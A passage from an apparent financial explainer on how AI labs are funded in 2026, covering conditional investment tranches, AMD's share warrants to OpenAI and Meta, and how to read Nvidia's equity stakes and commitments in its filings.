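If Nvidia did buy Anthropic shares, Anthropic would have received the money only if Nvidia bought them in the offering. Two days before the debut, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put the offering at 825 million shares, with Anthropic selling about 801 million and existing shareholders selling the rest. Almost all the money spent in the offering would therefore have gone to Anthropic. If Nvidia bought the shares on the stock exchange a day later, its money would have gone to whoever was selling them.

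### What a conditional $40 billion is worth

Expected value allows a rough comparison between a conditional promise and cash. It is the sum of each payment multiplied by its chance of being made. Discounting then adjusts for the wait. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $10 billion due in a year is worth about $9.1 billion today ($10 billion divided by 1.1).

In a hypothetical deal, an investor announces $40 billion for a lab. It pays $10 billion at signing, and three tranches of $10 billion each may follow after one, two and three years, with illustrative probabilities of 80%, 60% and 40%.

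| Payment | Amount ($ billion) | Chance | Expected value ($ billion) | Discounted value ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 10 | 100% | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| After one year | 10 | 80% | 8.00 | 7.27 |
| After two years | 10 | 60% | 6.00 | 4.96 |
| After three years | 10 | 40% | 4.00 | 3.01 |
| Total | 40 | | 28.00 | 25.24 |

On these assumptions, the $40 billion commitment is worth about $25 billion, two and a half times the cash paid at signing. The chance of non-payment accounts for $12 billion of the difference between $40 billion and $25 billion, and the wait for payment accounts for under $3 billion. If all three tranches came a year late but were just as likely to be paid, the value would fall by only another $1.4 billion.

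So far the example treats the tranches as independent, like coin tosses. In practice, whether each one is paid usually depends on some of the same things. If customers stop buying a lab's products, the lab will probably miss its next revenue target and all the later ones.

Suppose the chances stay at 80%, 60% and 40%, but the lab never receives a later tranche without the earlier ones. The expected value is still $28 billion, because it is the sum of the expected payments whether or not they depend on each other. But the range of likely outcomes becomes much wider. The chance that the lab gets nothing after the first $10 billion rises from about 5% to 20%, and the chance that it gets the full $40 billion rises from 19% to 40%.

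The expected value falls if each percentage assumes that the previous tranche has been paid. A 60% chance for the second tranche then becomes an overall chance of 80% × 60%, or 48%, and a 40% chance for the third becomes 48% × 40%, or about 19%.

| | Independent tranches | Same overall chances, linked tranches | Each chance assumes the previous payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $28.0 billion | $28.0 billion | $24.7 billion |
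| Discounted value | $25.2 billion | $25.2 billion | $22.7 billion |
| Chance of only the first $10 billion | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of the full $40 billion | 19% | 40% | 19% |

The averages are of limited use to the lab, which will receive $10, $20, $30 or $40 billion, never $28 billion. If it has promised to buy a fixed amount of computing, the 20% chance of getting only $10 billion may matter more to it than the average. Links between different investors' deals add to the risk of a shortfall. A lab with several investors whose payments are conditional can look well diversified, but one bad year could stop all those payments.

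The result is also only as reliable as the probabilities used. Lowering each of the three probabilities in the first table by ten percentage points reduces the expected value by $3 billion. An outsider valuing Amazon's $35 billion would have to guess how likely OpenAI is to reach milestones that aren't public.

### When the price is fixed in advance

Some contracts fix the price of later shares at signing, which changes how likely each tranche is to be paid. Suppose an investor may pay $10 billion in two years at a price that values the lab at $400 billion. Ignoring any new shares issued in between, the investor's shares will be worth about $20 billion if the lab is worth $800 billion by then, and about $5 billion if it is worth $200 billion.

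If the share price is fixed in advance, an investor that is free to choose will pay when the lab's value has doubled and not when it has halved. A lab with the choice would do the opposite. It would rather sell shares elsewhere at the higher market price when its value has doubled, and would call on the investor when its value has halved. A tranche that the lab controls can therefore act as insurance, while one that the investor controls tends to bring in money when the lab could easily raise it from others.

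If the contract instead uses the market price on the day, neither side gets a bargain. The tranche then depends more on whether the lab needs cash and whether the investor still wants a bigger stake.

Anthropic's valuation has risen enough to make this effect large. Google's first $10 billion and Amazon's first $5 billion were both priced at a valuation of $350 billion, according to Business Today's *Google to invest $10 billion in Anthropic, may add $30 billion more* (2026). Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and its IPO price of $83 a share valued it at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it may still have to issue, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026).

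If Google can also buy its remaining $30 billion of shares at the April price, it could receive shares worth up to about $129 billion, though the real figure would be lower because Anthropic has issued new shares since. Google would then have a strong reason to pay, and to waive any revenue target that Anthropic had missed. But if Google has to buy the later shares at the market price, it doesn't get that gain, and the targets matter much more. Published reports give the $350 billion valuation only for the first $10 billion.

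The same rise makes Anthropic less likely to use Amazon's facility. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed its S-1, by Mowshowitz's reading, and then raised most of another $81.3 billion. It has little need to draw on the facility soon, and a reason not to if the facility's price is below the market price. Amazon is most likely to pay the remaining money if markets turn against AI companies before 2029, when it might be paying while other investors would not.

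Amazon's contract with OpenAI fixes the share price. Amazon committed to buy 50,895,254 shares for just under $35 billion, or about $687.69 each, the same price as in its first $15 billion purchase. The price stays the same even if Amazon buys after OpenAI goes public, apart from adjustments for events such as a stock split. If OpenAI's shares become worth much more, Amazon can buy at a profit without waiting for a milestone.

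If the shares become worth less, Amazon would prefer not to buy them, but OpenAI can still force the purchase by reaching the milestones or listing. This protects OpenAI against a moderate fall in its value, but much less against a collapse, because a company in serious trouble may be unable to reach the milestones or list before the commitment runs out at the end of 2028.

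## When the vendor pays in its own shares: AMD's warrants

In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy AMD's chips, and AMD gave it a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each. Unlike Amazon and Google, which pay cash for stakes in AI labs, AMD gets no stake in OpenAI. By November 2026, OpenAI had probably not earned any of the shares.

### What AMD and OpenAI signed

AMD announced the deal two weeks after Nvidia's letter of intent, as a partnership to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing). Unlike Nvidia's deal at that stage, this one had a contract. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025) lists the warrant and a product purchase agreement under Item 1.01, the heading for definitive agreements, and includes a copy of the warrant with some parts blacked out.

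OpenAI made a binding commitment to buy only the first of the six gigawatts in the headline, from AMD's MI450 series of chips. AMD reported no such commitment for the other five, but the warrant gives OpenAI a reason to buy them.

OpenAI earns the shares in tranches, which depend on several things:

- **Purchases.** The first tranche vests after AMD delivers the first gigawatt. All 160 million shares can vest only once OpenAI has bought 6 gigawatts.
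- **AMD's share price.** Each tranche has a target, rising to $600 a share for the last one.
- **OpenAI's own milestones.** OpenAI must also meet technical and commercial conditions before it can use the rights that have vested.

Chip purchases by approved third parties count as well as OpenAI's own, so OpenAI could earn shares on equipment that a cloud company has bought and rents to it.

AMD withheld the number of shares in each tranche, the earlier price targets and the details of OpenAI's milestones. It also described the trigger for the first tranche inconsistently, as "deployment" of a gigawatt in the press release but as delivery in the 8-K. The 8-K is safer to rely on because AMD wrote it to summarize the contract. Delivered chips can wait months for a building or a power connection, so the first tranche could vest well before OpenAI has a working gigawatt.

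Any shares OpenAI hasn't earned lapse on October 5, 2030, or sooner if AMD terminates the purchase agreement for cause.

### What 160 million shares are worth

At one cent a share, OpenAI would pay $1.6 million for all 160 million shares, so the warrant, once fully vested, is worth almost exactly as much as the shares.

AMD (2026) gives a closing price of $143.81 for June 27, 2025, about three months before the deal. EconoTimes' *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry* (2026) gives two closing prices from the following autumn. In the latest valuation, Scott's *AMD (NASDAQ: AMD) Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion* (2026) puts OpenAI's shares at roughly $72.6 billion on November 24, which implies a price of about $454 a share.

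| | AMD share price | Value of 160 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| June 27, 2025 | $143.81 | $23.0 billion |
| October 30, 2026 | $504.80 | $80.8 billion |
| November 2, 2026 | $466.84 | $74.7 billion |
| November 24, 2026 | About $454 | $72.6 billion |
| Target for the last tranche | $600 | $96.0 billion |

The warrant's value fell by $6 billion between a Friday close and the following Monday's, so any dollar figure for this deal needs a date. The table also assumes that OpenAI has earned every share. The warrant is worth less than the table shows because it may never vest in full.

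The warrant is worth most to OpenAI when the deal succeeds, because its value is the number of shares OpenAI has earned multiplied by their price, and success tends to raise both. The next table assumes, for illustration, that one sixth of the shares vest with each gigawatt and that AMD's share price meets each tranche's target.

| OpenAI buys | Shares earned | AMD share price | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
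| 1 gigawatt | 26.7 million | $144 | $3.8 billion |
| 3 gigawatts | 80 million | $300 | $24 billion |
| 6 gigawatts | 160 million | $600 | $96 billion |

OpenAI buys six times as much in the last row as in the first, and earns 25 times as much. The price targets also mean that a small difference in AMD's share price can change OpenAI's payout by billions of dollars. If the shares never rose above $599, OpenAI could buy all 6 gigawatts and still not receive the last tranche, worth $16 billion on these assumptions.

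This makes the warrant an unreliable source of money in a slump. If demand for AI fell, OpenAI would probably buy fewer AMD chips while AMD's shares dropped below the warrant's price targets, so the warrant would bring in little or nothing when OpenAI needed money most. Anthropic, by contrast, can draw on Amazon's facility in a slump, when other investors may have withdrawn.

OpenAI can also profit from AMD's success elsewhere. AMD's share price roughly tripled between June 2025 and November 2026. Its sales of server processors to both cloud companies and other businesses also more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026).

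### How OpenAI could turn shares into chips

Once a tranche has vested and OpenAI has met the other conditions, it can exercise the warrant by paying one cent a share. It can also choose a "cashless exercise", in which it gives up a few shares instead of paying. The warrant sets the number it receives as

X = Y × (A − B) / A

where Y is the number of shares it exercises, A is AMD's recent average share price and B is the one-cent exercise price. At $454 a share, OpenAI would give up about 3,500 of its 160 million shares and keep the rest.

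AMD then has five business days to deliver the shares, or longer if the purchase needs antitrust clearance. OpenAI can sell them on the stock market, subject to securities law. It can also require AMD to register the shares for a public sale of at least $100 million. OpenAI generally can't sell the warrant itself to an outsider, so it can't easily raise cash from shares it hasn't earned yet.

If OpenAI sells its AMD shares, the money comes from the investors who buy them. OpenAI can spend it on anything, including more AMD chips, which would help it earn the next tranche of warrants.

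The warrant shares could be worth a lot compared with the cost of the chips. On its November 2025 earnings call, AMD estimated that the deal could bring in well over $100 billion of revenue, according to a summary by VectorShift. That would be at least $17 billion a gigawatt. If the tranches are equal, OpenAI could sell the shares from one gigawatt for about $12 billion at the November 2026 price, enough to pay for up to 70% of the next gigawatt. At the June 2025 price, the same shares would have raised less than $4 billion.

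The warrant can't pay for the first gigawatt, though, because AMD has to deliver that before any shares vest. When the companies announced the deal, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ said it was unclear how OpenAI would fund its purchases. OpenAI had reportedly had about $4.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2025 and used up $2.5 billion in cash.

### What it costs AMD's shareholders

AMD creates new shares to honor the warrant, which dilutes existing shareholders' stakes. It had 1,630 million shares outstanding in January 2026. Adding 160 million would bring the total to 1,790 million, and OpenAI would own 8.9% of them. A shareholder who owned 1% of AMD beforehand would then own about 0.91%.

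Shareholders still come out ahead if the deal adds more than 9.8% to AMD's total value (160 million warrant shares divided by 1,630 million existing shares). At the June 2025 share price, AMD was worth about $234 billion, so the deal needed to add about $23 billion for them to break even. AMD's value has since risen by about $500 billion, but nobody can say how much of that came from OpenAI's business.

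The warrant has a cost even though AMD pays no cash. AMD could instead have sold 160 million new shares to investors for about $72.6 billion at the November price. Buying back the same number of shares to undo the dilution would cost the same amount at that price, more than five times AMD's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

### How the warrant reduces revenue

When a vendor buys shares in a lab for cash, it records them as an asset. AMD receives no shares in OpenAI, so it has no such asset to record. Accountants instead treat the warrant as a payment to a customer. *FASB issues guidance on share-based consideration issued to a customer* (2025), by the accounting firm RSM, explains that such incentives can take the form of cash, credit or shares. The vendor generally subtracts them from the price of what it sells, unless it is buying a separate product or service from the customer.

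The accounting then works as follows:

1. The vendor estimates the warrant's fair value on the grant date, usually the day the parties agree its terms. Share-price targets lower this value because the shares might never reach them.
2. It estimates how many shares the customer will earn through its purchases.
3. Each time it sells chips, it subtracts a proportional part of the warrant's value from revenue. It adds the same amount to shareholders' equity, and no cash moves.
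4. It keeps using the grant-date value per share, even if its share price later rises or falls.

Suppose a vendor expects to sell a customer 6 gigawatts of chips at $20 billion per gigawatt, $120 billion in total. It grants the customer a warrant for 160 million shares with a fair value of $90 a share, which comes to $14.4 billion, or 12% of the sales.

| | One gigawatt | Six gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
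| Customer pays in cash | $20.0 billion | $120.0 billion |
| Vendor deducts for the warrant | $2.4 billion | $14.4 billion |
| Vendor reports as revenue | $17.6 billion | $105.6 billion |

If the chips cost $10 billion a gigawatt to make, the warrant reduces the vendor's gross profit on each gigawatt from $10 billion to $7.6 billion. The vendor still receives the same cash, so the deduction makes its profit look worse than its cash flow.

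If the vendor's shares reach $450 by the time the customer has earned them all, the customer gets shares worth $72 billion. The vendor has still deducted only $14.4 billion from revenue, because the accounting uses the value of the promise when the vendor made it. To find out what shareholders eventually gave up, a reader has to multiply the number of shares by the current price.

### What the 2025 rule change does

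The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting rules, revised this treatment in May 2025 in its update ASU 2025-04. Companies had disagreed about how to classify a warrant that vests as a customer buys more. According to IAS Plus, some treated a purchase target as a performance condition, a goal the customer might not reach. Others treated it as a service condition, which normally means staying in a relationship for a set time.

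The choice affected when the vendor recorded revenue. Under the service approach, the vendor could assume the customer would earn every share and correct the figures only when the customer lost the right to them. Under the performance approach, the vendor had to judge whether the customer would probably reach the target.

FASB settled the matter by defining purchase targets, including those based on potential purchases, as performance conditions. For awards with a genuine service condition, companies must now estimate how many awards their customers will forfeit, according to the accounting firm Baker Tilly. BDO's *Share-based Consideration Payable to a Customer* explains that FASB also clarified that companies must value these awards under the rules for share-based payments, not the separate limit on including uncertain amounts in revenue.

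The change matters most for warrants that vest late. Suppose the whole warrant in the same example vests only at 6 gigawatts, and the vendor expects the customer to stop at 3. Under the old service approach, the vendor could deduct $7.2 billion from revenue while selling those 3 gigawatts, then add it all back when the warrant lapsed. Under the new rule, it deducts nothing because it doesn't expect the customer to reach the target. If 6 gigawatts later became probable, the vendor would have to catch up on the deductions it had skipped.

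The update gives a more accurate picture of expected sales, but it also makes revenue depend more on management's forecasts. It takes effect for financial years beginning after December 15, 2026, and companies may adopt it early, according to *FASB clarifies guidance on share-based consideration* (2025) by the accounting firm EY. AMD's next financial year starts in late December, so the rule will apply to it almost as soon as it takes effect.

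### What AMD had delivered by November 2026

AMD began shipping the MI455X, a chip in the MI450 series, in volume in the third quarter of 2026. Lisa Su, its chief executive, told analysts on November 3 that OpenAI, Meta and other customers had their first Helios racks (cabinets of these chips) running. She did not announce that OpenAI had received a full gigawatt of chips.

AMD's revenue suggests that OpenAI was still far short of one gigawatt. All of AMD's data center products, including ordinary server processors, brought in $8.5 billion that quarter. One gigawatt would bring in about twice that at the price implied by AMD's own estimate of the deal. OpenAI probably won't reach the first gigawatt by the end of the year, because AMD expects fourth-quarter revenue of only about $17 billion from its entire business. That forecast comes from *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), an account of the earnings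 call by the Chinese financial site 东方财富网.

The first tranche had therefore almost certainly not vested by the end of September. AMD's share count supports this. AMD (2026) used 1,632 million shares to calculate basic earnings per share for the quarter to June 27, and 1,659 million for diluted earnings per share, which include some shares it may have to issue later. The difference of 27 million would have to cover employees' share awards as well as any warrant shares. Companies generally leave shares out of the diluted count until the conditions for issuing them are met, so the figure is not a reliable guide to future dilution.

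Although AMD paid out no cash, the warrants have already reduced its profits, because the deductions begin with the first sales. AMD recorded a charge of $1,097 million in the third quarter for its warrants to OpenAI and Meta, according to Colliander's *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* (2026). The charge was 66 cents per diluted share and came as MI450 shipments began, as reported in International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026).

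It is not clear how much of the charge AMD deducted from revenue, or how much of it relates to OpenAI. The charge is surprisingly large for such early deliveries. AMD expects its AI-chip sales to overtake its server-processor sales only in the fourth quarter, so AI chips probably made up no more than half of the $8.5 billion in the third. The charge would then equal at least a quarter of AI-chip sales, even though several of the customers behind those sales don't hold these warrants. AMD may have put a high value on the warrants, or the charge may include more than the quarter's proportional share. The charge is still less than 1% of the $145 billion that all the shares would have been worth in late November.

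### The same offer to Meta

In February 2026 AMD gave Meta a warrant on almost the same terms. AMD's filing, as published by Boardroom Alpha, shows that Meta can also earn 160 million shares by buying 6 gigawatts, with a final share-price target of $600. Meta's first tranche vests when AMD ships the first gigawatt, slightly before delivery.

If both customers earned all the shares under their warrants, AMD would issue 320 million shares, and the two customers would together own about a sixth of the company. The deals would then have to add nearly 20% to AMD's value for existing shareholders to break even.

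The volumes required make full vesting uncertain. AMD and its customers plan roughly 3 gigawatts of deployments in 2027. Even if every chip went to OpenAI and Meta, they would need four years at that rate to reach a combined 12 gigawatts, and OpenAI's warrant expires in October 2030. AMD will have to deliver considerably more each year for both warrants to vest in full, particularly as Anthropic, Microsoft and Oracle are also installing its racks.

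### Is it a discount, or is AMD buying demand?

In the warrant's opening paragraph, AMD and OpenAI called it "a material inducement" for OpenAI to sign the supply agreement, but in the tax clause they agreed to treat it as "a sales discount or allowance". If the warrant is a discount, AMD's chips are cheaper than their cash price suggests, and investors can judge the deal by the lower price. If AMD is buying demand, OpenAI may be ordering chips partly to get the shares, and could stop once it has earned them all.

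The warrants can be seen as a discount because OpenAI has to buy chips before it gets the shares, much like a shop customer collecting a rebate. Accounting rules also require AMD to report less revenue because of the warrants. Discounts are meant to increase demand, so the orders aren't fake just because AMD offered the warrants to win them.

An ordinary rebate has a fixed size, but this one grows with AMD's share price, which a large order can itself push up. If the tranches are equal, OpenAI would have earned less than $4 billion of shares, at the June 2025 price, on at least $17 billion of chips. It would still have been paying $13 billion or more, a strong sign that it wanted the chips. At the November 2026 price, the same contract would give it $12 billion of shares, and its net cost could be as low as $5 billion. That is much closer to paying the customer to buy, so the order is much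 weaker evidence of what the chips are worth to OpenAI.

Meta's warrant complicates the criticism that AMD is propping up a customer that can't afford its products. Meta is large and profitable and can pay for chips without AMD's help. AMD offered it the same number of shares anyway, which suggests that AMD used the warrants to win very large orders from customers who could have gone to Nvidia.

There are also signs of demand that AMD didn't pay for with these warrants. Anthropic, Microsoft and Oracle are not party to either warrant, but they were among the first to run Helios racks. Their first installations are small, so their later orders will be better evidence. AMD's management also said in November that demand exceeded what it could supply.

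"Discount" is the more accurate word for the deal as signed, as long as investors count it as one. AMD's preferred measure of profit, $2.09 a share for the third quarter, excludes the warrant charge. A cash discount would have reduced that figure. Subtracting the charge of 66 cents a share gives $1.43, about a third less.

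## Finding the cash in the vendor's accounts: Nvidia's equity stakes

AMD's warrants cost it no cash, but Nvidia buys its stakes in AI labs with money, and its accounts record the payments. A single quarterly report shows $99 billion invested in other companies, $42 billion spent on them in six months, and $25 billion still to be paid. These figures are easy to confuse, but only the $42 billion is cash that Nvidia paid in the period.

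The figures come from the 10-Q that Nvidia (2026) filed for the quarter ended July 26, 2026. This is the second quarter of Nvidia's fiscal 2027, which runs from January 26, 2026 to January 31, 2027.

### Start with the cash-flow statement

Nvidia's cash flow statement lists what it paid for shares in other companies as "Purchases of equity securities", under investing activities. It paid $42.4 billion in the six months to July 26, compared with $1.2 billion in the same months of 2025. It also received $7.2 billion from selling such shares, so the net outflow was $35.2 billion.

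Nvidia's operations brought in $74.4 billion of cash over the same six months, and it spent the equivalent of 57% of that on other companies' shares. It spent slightly less, $39.0 billion, on buying back its own shares. In June it also borrowed $25 billion by selling bonds "for general corporate purposes". All this money goes into one pool, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the bonds paid for the stakes.

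Two nearby lines in the accounts are not equity stakes. Nvidia spent $21.8 billion on debt securities, mostly to store spare cash, and by July almost all of that portfolio was in US government debt. It also paid $2.9 billion to Groq, the chip designer whose technology it licensed in December 2025. That payment appears under financing activities because it was a late instalment on the license, and Nvidia got no shares for it.

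A cash-flow statement starts with net income and removes whatever didn't bring in cash from operations. Near the top of its statement, Nvidia therefore subtracts $23.7 billion of "Gains from equity securities", which it had counted as profit because its stakes had risen in value. If it sold any of those shares, the cash is in the $7.2 billion of sales.

A 10-Q gives cash flows for the financial year to date, so the $42.4 billion covers two quarters. Spending in the second quarter alone is that figure minus the total in the first-quarter report.

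Nvidia doesn't say in the statement whom it paid. It puts new shares bought from a lab on the same line as shares bought from the lab's employees or early investors, even though the lab gets no money when those holders sell.

### Rebuild the balance for private companies

Most AI labs were private companies in July 2026, so the next place to look is Nvidia's note on non-marketable securities. A table in the note, often called a roll-forward, shows how the balance changed over the period. Nvidia gives figures for the latest quarter and for the six months, and subtracting the first from the second gives the figures for the quarter to April.

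| $ million | Quarter to April 26 | Quarter to July 26 | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening balance | 22,251 | 42,336 | 22,251 |
| Net additions | +17,899 | +13,106 | +31,005 |
| Unrealized gains | +2,604 | +4,900 | +7,504 |
| Moved to other lines | −389 | −12,323 | −12,712 |
| Impairments and unrealized losses | −29 | −121 | −150 |
| Closing balance | 42,336 | 47,898 | 47,898 |

Net additions are the closest figure in this table to cash spent. The two can differ because net additions subtract disposals and can include shares acquired without paying money. They were close in the April quarter, when Nvidia said it spent $18.6 billion on private companies and infrastructure funds. The table shows $17.9 billion of net additions for private companies, and Nvidia's April balance sheet implies about $1.0 billion more for the funds.

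Unrealized gains are increases in the value of shares that Nvidia still owns. Impairments and unrealized losses are the decreases. Neither involves a payment.

The $12.7 billion that moved to other lines was mainly stakes that Nvidia had to reclassify because the companies' shares had begun trading publicly. Nvidia still owned the shares, and no cash changed hands. The reclassification is why the private balance rose by only $5.6 billion in the July quarter, even though Nvidia added $13.1 billion of stakes and marked up its existing ones by $4.9 billion. The closing balances alone would therefore suggest that Nvidia's investing had slowed far more than it had.

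The balance sheet shows a slightly larger figure, $51.2 billion. The extra $3.3 billion is invested in what Nvidia calls infrastructure financiers. Nvidia uses the equity method for these stakes, recording its share of the financiers' profits or losses. The financiers' money may help build the data centers that labs use, but it doesn't give a lab any cash for its shares.

About $31.0 billion of the $42.4 billion in purchases, or 73%, therefore seems to have gone into private companies of all kinds. Around $3 billion went to the infrastructure financiers, which leaves about $8 billion for shares in public companies.

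### How a stake gains value without a payment

Nvidia values its stakes in public companies from their daily market prices. A private lab may sell shares only once or twice a year. For private stakes, Nvidia uses the "measurement alternative", described in *Non-marketable Equity Securities*, a note from its annual report. It starts with what it paid and subtracts any impairment (a write-down for a loss of value). It then adjusts the result up or down when someone buys the same or similar shares in the company at a new price.

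Suppose a vendor buys 100 million shares in a lab at $50 each.

| Event | Vendor's cash | Carrying value afterwards | Effect on vendor's profit before tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor buys the shares at $50 | Pays $5 billion | $5 billion | None |
| Lab sells similar shares to other investors at $80 | None | $8 billion | $3 billion gain |
| A year passes with no share sales | None | $8 billion | None |
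| Lab sells similar shares at $60 | None | $6 billion | $2 billion loss |
| Vendor sells all its shares at $60 | Receives $6 billion | Zero | None |

The vendor ends up with $1 billion more than it paid. It first reports a gain of $3 billion, then a loss of $2 billion, and for at least a year its balance sheet lists the shares, which cost $5 billion, at $8 billion. Regardless of these changes in value, the lab received $5 billion from the vendor, assuming the vendor bought the shares directly from the lab.

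The new price may need adjusting because investors in a later round often get better rights, such as being repaid first if somebody buys the lab. The vendor's older shares would then be worth less than $80. Nvidia says it adjusts for such rights, for volatility and for how long it expects to wait before it can sell the shares.

Under the rule, a vendor also can't mark up a private stake until a share sale supports the higher value, however well the lab is doing. But it must write the stake down if there are clear signs of trouble, even without a sale. Carrying values can therefore lag behind a lab's fortunes by months, especially in a boom.

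The carrying value can also rise by much more than the vendor spends. If the vendor joins the $80 round and buys another 5 million shares for $400 million, the carrying value of its stake goes from $5 billion to $8.4 billion. A headline saying that the vendor's investment in the lab had grown by $3.4 billion would match the accounts, but the vendor would have paid less than an eighth of that.

Nvidia reports how much of its own private balance comes from such changes. On July 26 the stakes included $9.1 billion of cumulative gains and $250 million of cumulative losses and impairments. Subtracting the net gain from the $47.9 billion balance gives an original cost of about $39 billion. Most of the balance is therefore money Nvidia put in, much of it so recently that prices have had little time to change.

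### Why $99 billion is not what Nvidia spent

Adding up all of Nvidia's equity holdings takes figures from three lines of the balance sheet:

- $42.8 billion is in marketable equity securities, which are stakes in public companies.
- $5.0 billion is in "Other assets". These are also shares in public companies, but restrictions prevent Nvidia from selling them for some time, in some cases until December 2027.
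- $51.2 billion is in non-marketable securities.

The $98.9 billion total is a carrying value. It comes from the January total plus the cash and gains added since.

| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Equity holdings on January 25 | 39,977 |
| Cash paid for shares | +42,404 |
| Cash received from selling shares | −7,241 |
| Net gains | +23,707 |
| Expected holdings on July 26 | 98,847 |
| Reported holdings on July 26 | 98,897 |

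The expected and reported totals differ by only $50 million. Nvidia's holdings grew by $58.9 billion in six months, and about 40% of that growth came from rising prices. Counting the whole increase as spending would overstate Nvidia's net cash investment by more than $23 billion.

It is harder to tell how much of the $98.9 billion Nvidia paid, because the January figure also includes gains from earlier periods. The private stakes include almost $9 billion of net gains, and Nvidia recorded another $12.5 billion of gains over the six months on public shares it still held in July. At least $21 billion of the total is therefore probably a rise in value, which would mean Nvidia paid at most about $78 billion.

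Nvidia also could not quickly turn the $98.9 billion back into cash. Of its $47.7 billion of public shares, $36.9 billion were under short-term restrictions on selling, and the private stakes have no public market.

Gains on shares also raise Nvidia's reported profit. Under standard US accounting rules, it earned $118.0 billion in the six months. Nvidia's preferred measure was $99.5 billion, mostly because it leaves out those gains, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. Unlike AMD's exclusion of its warrant charge, this exclusion makes the company look less profitable, and it gives a better idea of what Nvidia earns from selling chips.

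By October 25, Nvidia's investments in other companies had reached $109.7 billion, according to Webindia123's *NVIDIA's investments in other companies surge to USD 109.7 billion, revenue doubles* (2026). This total includes $44.2 billion of marketable securities and $65.5 billion of non-marketable securities. It excludes public shares under "Other assets", so the comparable July figure is $93.9 billion, not $98.9 billion. On that basis, the holdings grew by $15.8 billion in the quarter.

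### Find the unpaid promises in the commitments note

Investments that Nvidia has promised but not yet made appear in the "Equity investments" row of its commitments note, not on its balance sheet. They totaled $25 billion on July 26. Nvidia expected to pay $18 billion of that in the rest of fiscal 2027, $3 billion in fiscal 2028, and $2 billion in each of the following two years.

The $18 billion appears under the column heading "Remainder of 2027", which refers to Nvidia's fiscal year and covers the six months from late July 2026 to January 31, 2027.

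Accountants don't treat Nvidia's promise to buy $25 billion of shares as a debt. A company records a liability when it owes something for what it has already received, or when a past event has left it with a cost it can't avoid. Nvidia hasn't received these shares yet, and some sellers may have to meet conditions before delivering them. When Nvidia pays, it will get shares worth about as much as the cash it gives up, so the purchase won't make it richer or poorer that day.

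By January, Nvidia had the Groq license but still owed $3.9 billion of the price, which it recorded as a liability. It then paid $2.9 billion, and by July the liability had fallen to about $1.0 billion. A reader could closely match that drop to the payment in the cash-flow statement. Nvidia's equity commitments can't be traced this way because they reach the balance sheet only when Nvidia pays.

Nvidia describes the $25 billion as "subject to certain contingencies" but doesn't say what they are or which investments they apply to. The payment dates are therefore Nvidia's expectations. If a lab misses a milestone, a payment due in January could slip into the next financial year or never happen. The row may also leave out optional investments, such as the rest of the $100 billion in Nvidia's 2025 letter to OpenAI.

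Some of the $25 billion isn't for labs. Nvidia lists the recipients as AI model makers, infrastructure financiers and other private companies, without splitting the total among them. In another note, Nvidia discloses that it could lose up to $4.7 billion on certain infrastructure financiers, counting both its existing stakes and the money it has committed to invest later. Its stakes in all such financiers were worth $3.3 billion, so it had probably committed to invest at least $1.4 billion more in them.

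The equity row is also a small part of a table that totaled $366 billion in July. Most of that was for supplies and manufacturing capacity, and these commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion by October 25, according to the South Korean news site inews24. A headline about Nvidia's soaring commitments can therefore be true even if Nvidia has promised nothing more to any lab. The same table includes $29 billion of cloud computing that Nvidia will rent for its own research. Nvidia's guarantees and its agreements to rent capacity back from AI clouds are in separate tables, and none of these amounts belongs in the $25 billion.

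Adding the $25 billion to the cost of Nvidia's stakes gives an estimate of how much cash it will have invested once it has kept all its promises. Adding it to the $98.9 billion gives about $124 billion, which isn't a useful total because it combines promised future cash with shares valued at current prices.

### Do the promises turn into payments?

Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to October 25, up from $4.95 billion a year earlier, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026). It spent $42.4 billion of that in the first six months, which leaves about $15.7 billion for the third quarter.

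Nearly all of that cash appears to have gone into private companies and infrastructure financiers. Nvidia's non-marketable securities rose by $14.4 billion in the quarter, even after a $1 billion loss on these stakes that Osmonbekov also reports. Without the loss, they would have risen by about $15.4 billion, very close to the cash Nvidia spent. If Nvidia had spent much of the cash on public shares, the rise would have been well below that amount.

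Nvidia's net gain on all its equity holdings also fell, from $15.9 billion in the first quarter to $7.8 billion in the second and $1.8 billion in the third. The growth in its holdings from July to October was therefore a fairly good guide to its spending, though it had been a poor one in the first half of the year.

In July, Nvidia expected to pay $18 billion of its commitments over two quarters. In the first of those quarters, it spent $15.7 billion on shares, or 87% of that amount. This is consistent with Nvidia meeting its commitments on schedule or early, and would be hard to reconcile with the $25 billion being mostly for show. But it doesn't prove that Nvidia was paying those commitments, because some of the $15.7 billion may have gone to deals it signed after July and paid for immediately. Such deals never appear in the commitments row of a quarterly report.

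Nvidia had $27 billion of equity commitments in April and $25 billion in July, and it made $13.1 billion of net additions to its private stakes in between. If all of those additions had come from the April commitments and Nvidia had made no new ones, the total would have fallen to about $14 billion. The difference of about $11 billion must therefore come from new commitments, payments for deals that were never counted as commitments, or both.

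The change in the commitments row can be written as a sum:

closing commitments = opening commitments + new promises − payments on old promises − promises that lapsed

Nvidia publishes only the opening and closing figures. For the quarter to October, the benchmark is about $9 billion, the $25 billion less the $15.7 billion Nvidia spent. If the equity row in the November filing is higher, Nvidia has made new promises or spent some of the $15.7 billion on other deals; if it is lower, some promises have lapsed or Nvidia has withdrawn them. If the row stays near $25 billion quarter after quarter, Nvidia could be paying on time and signing new deals, or never paying, and the purchases line in the cash-flow statement shows which.

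### Which of the money went to AI labs?

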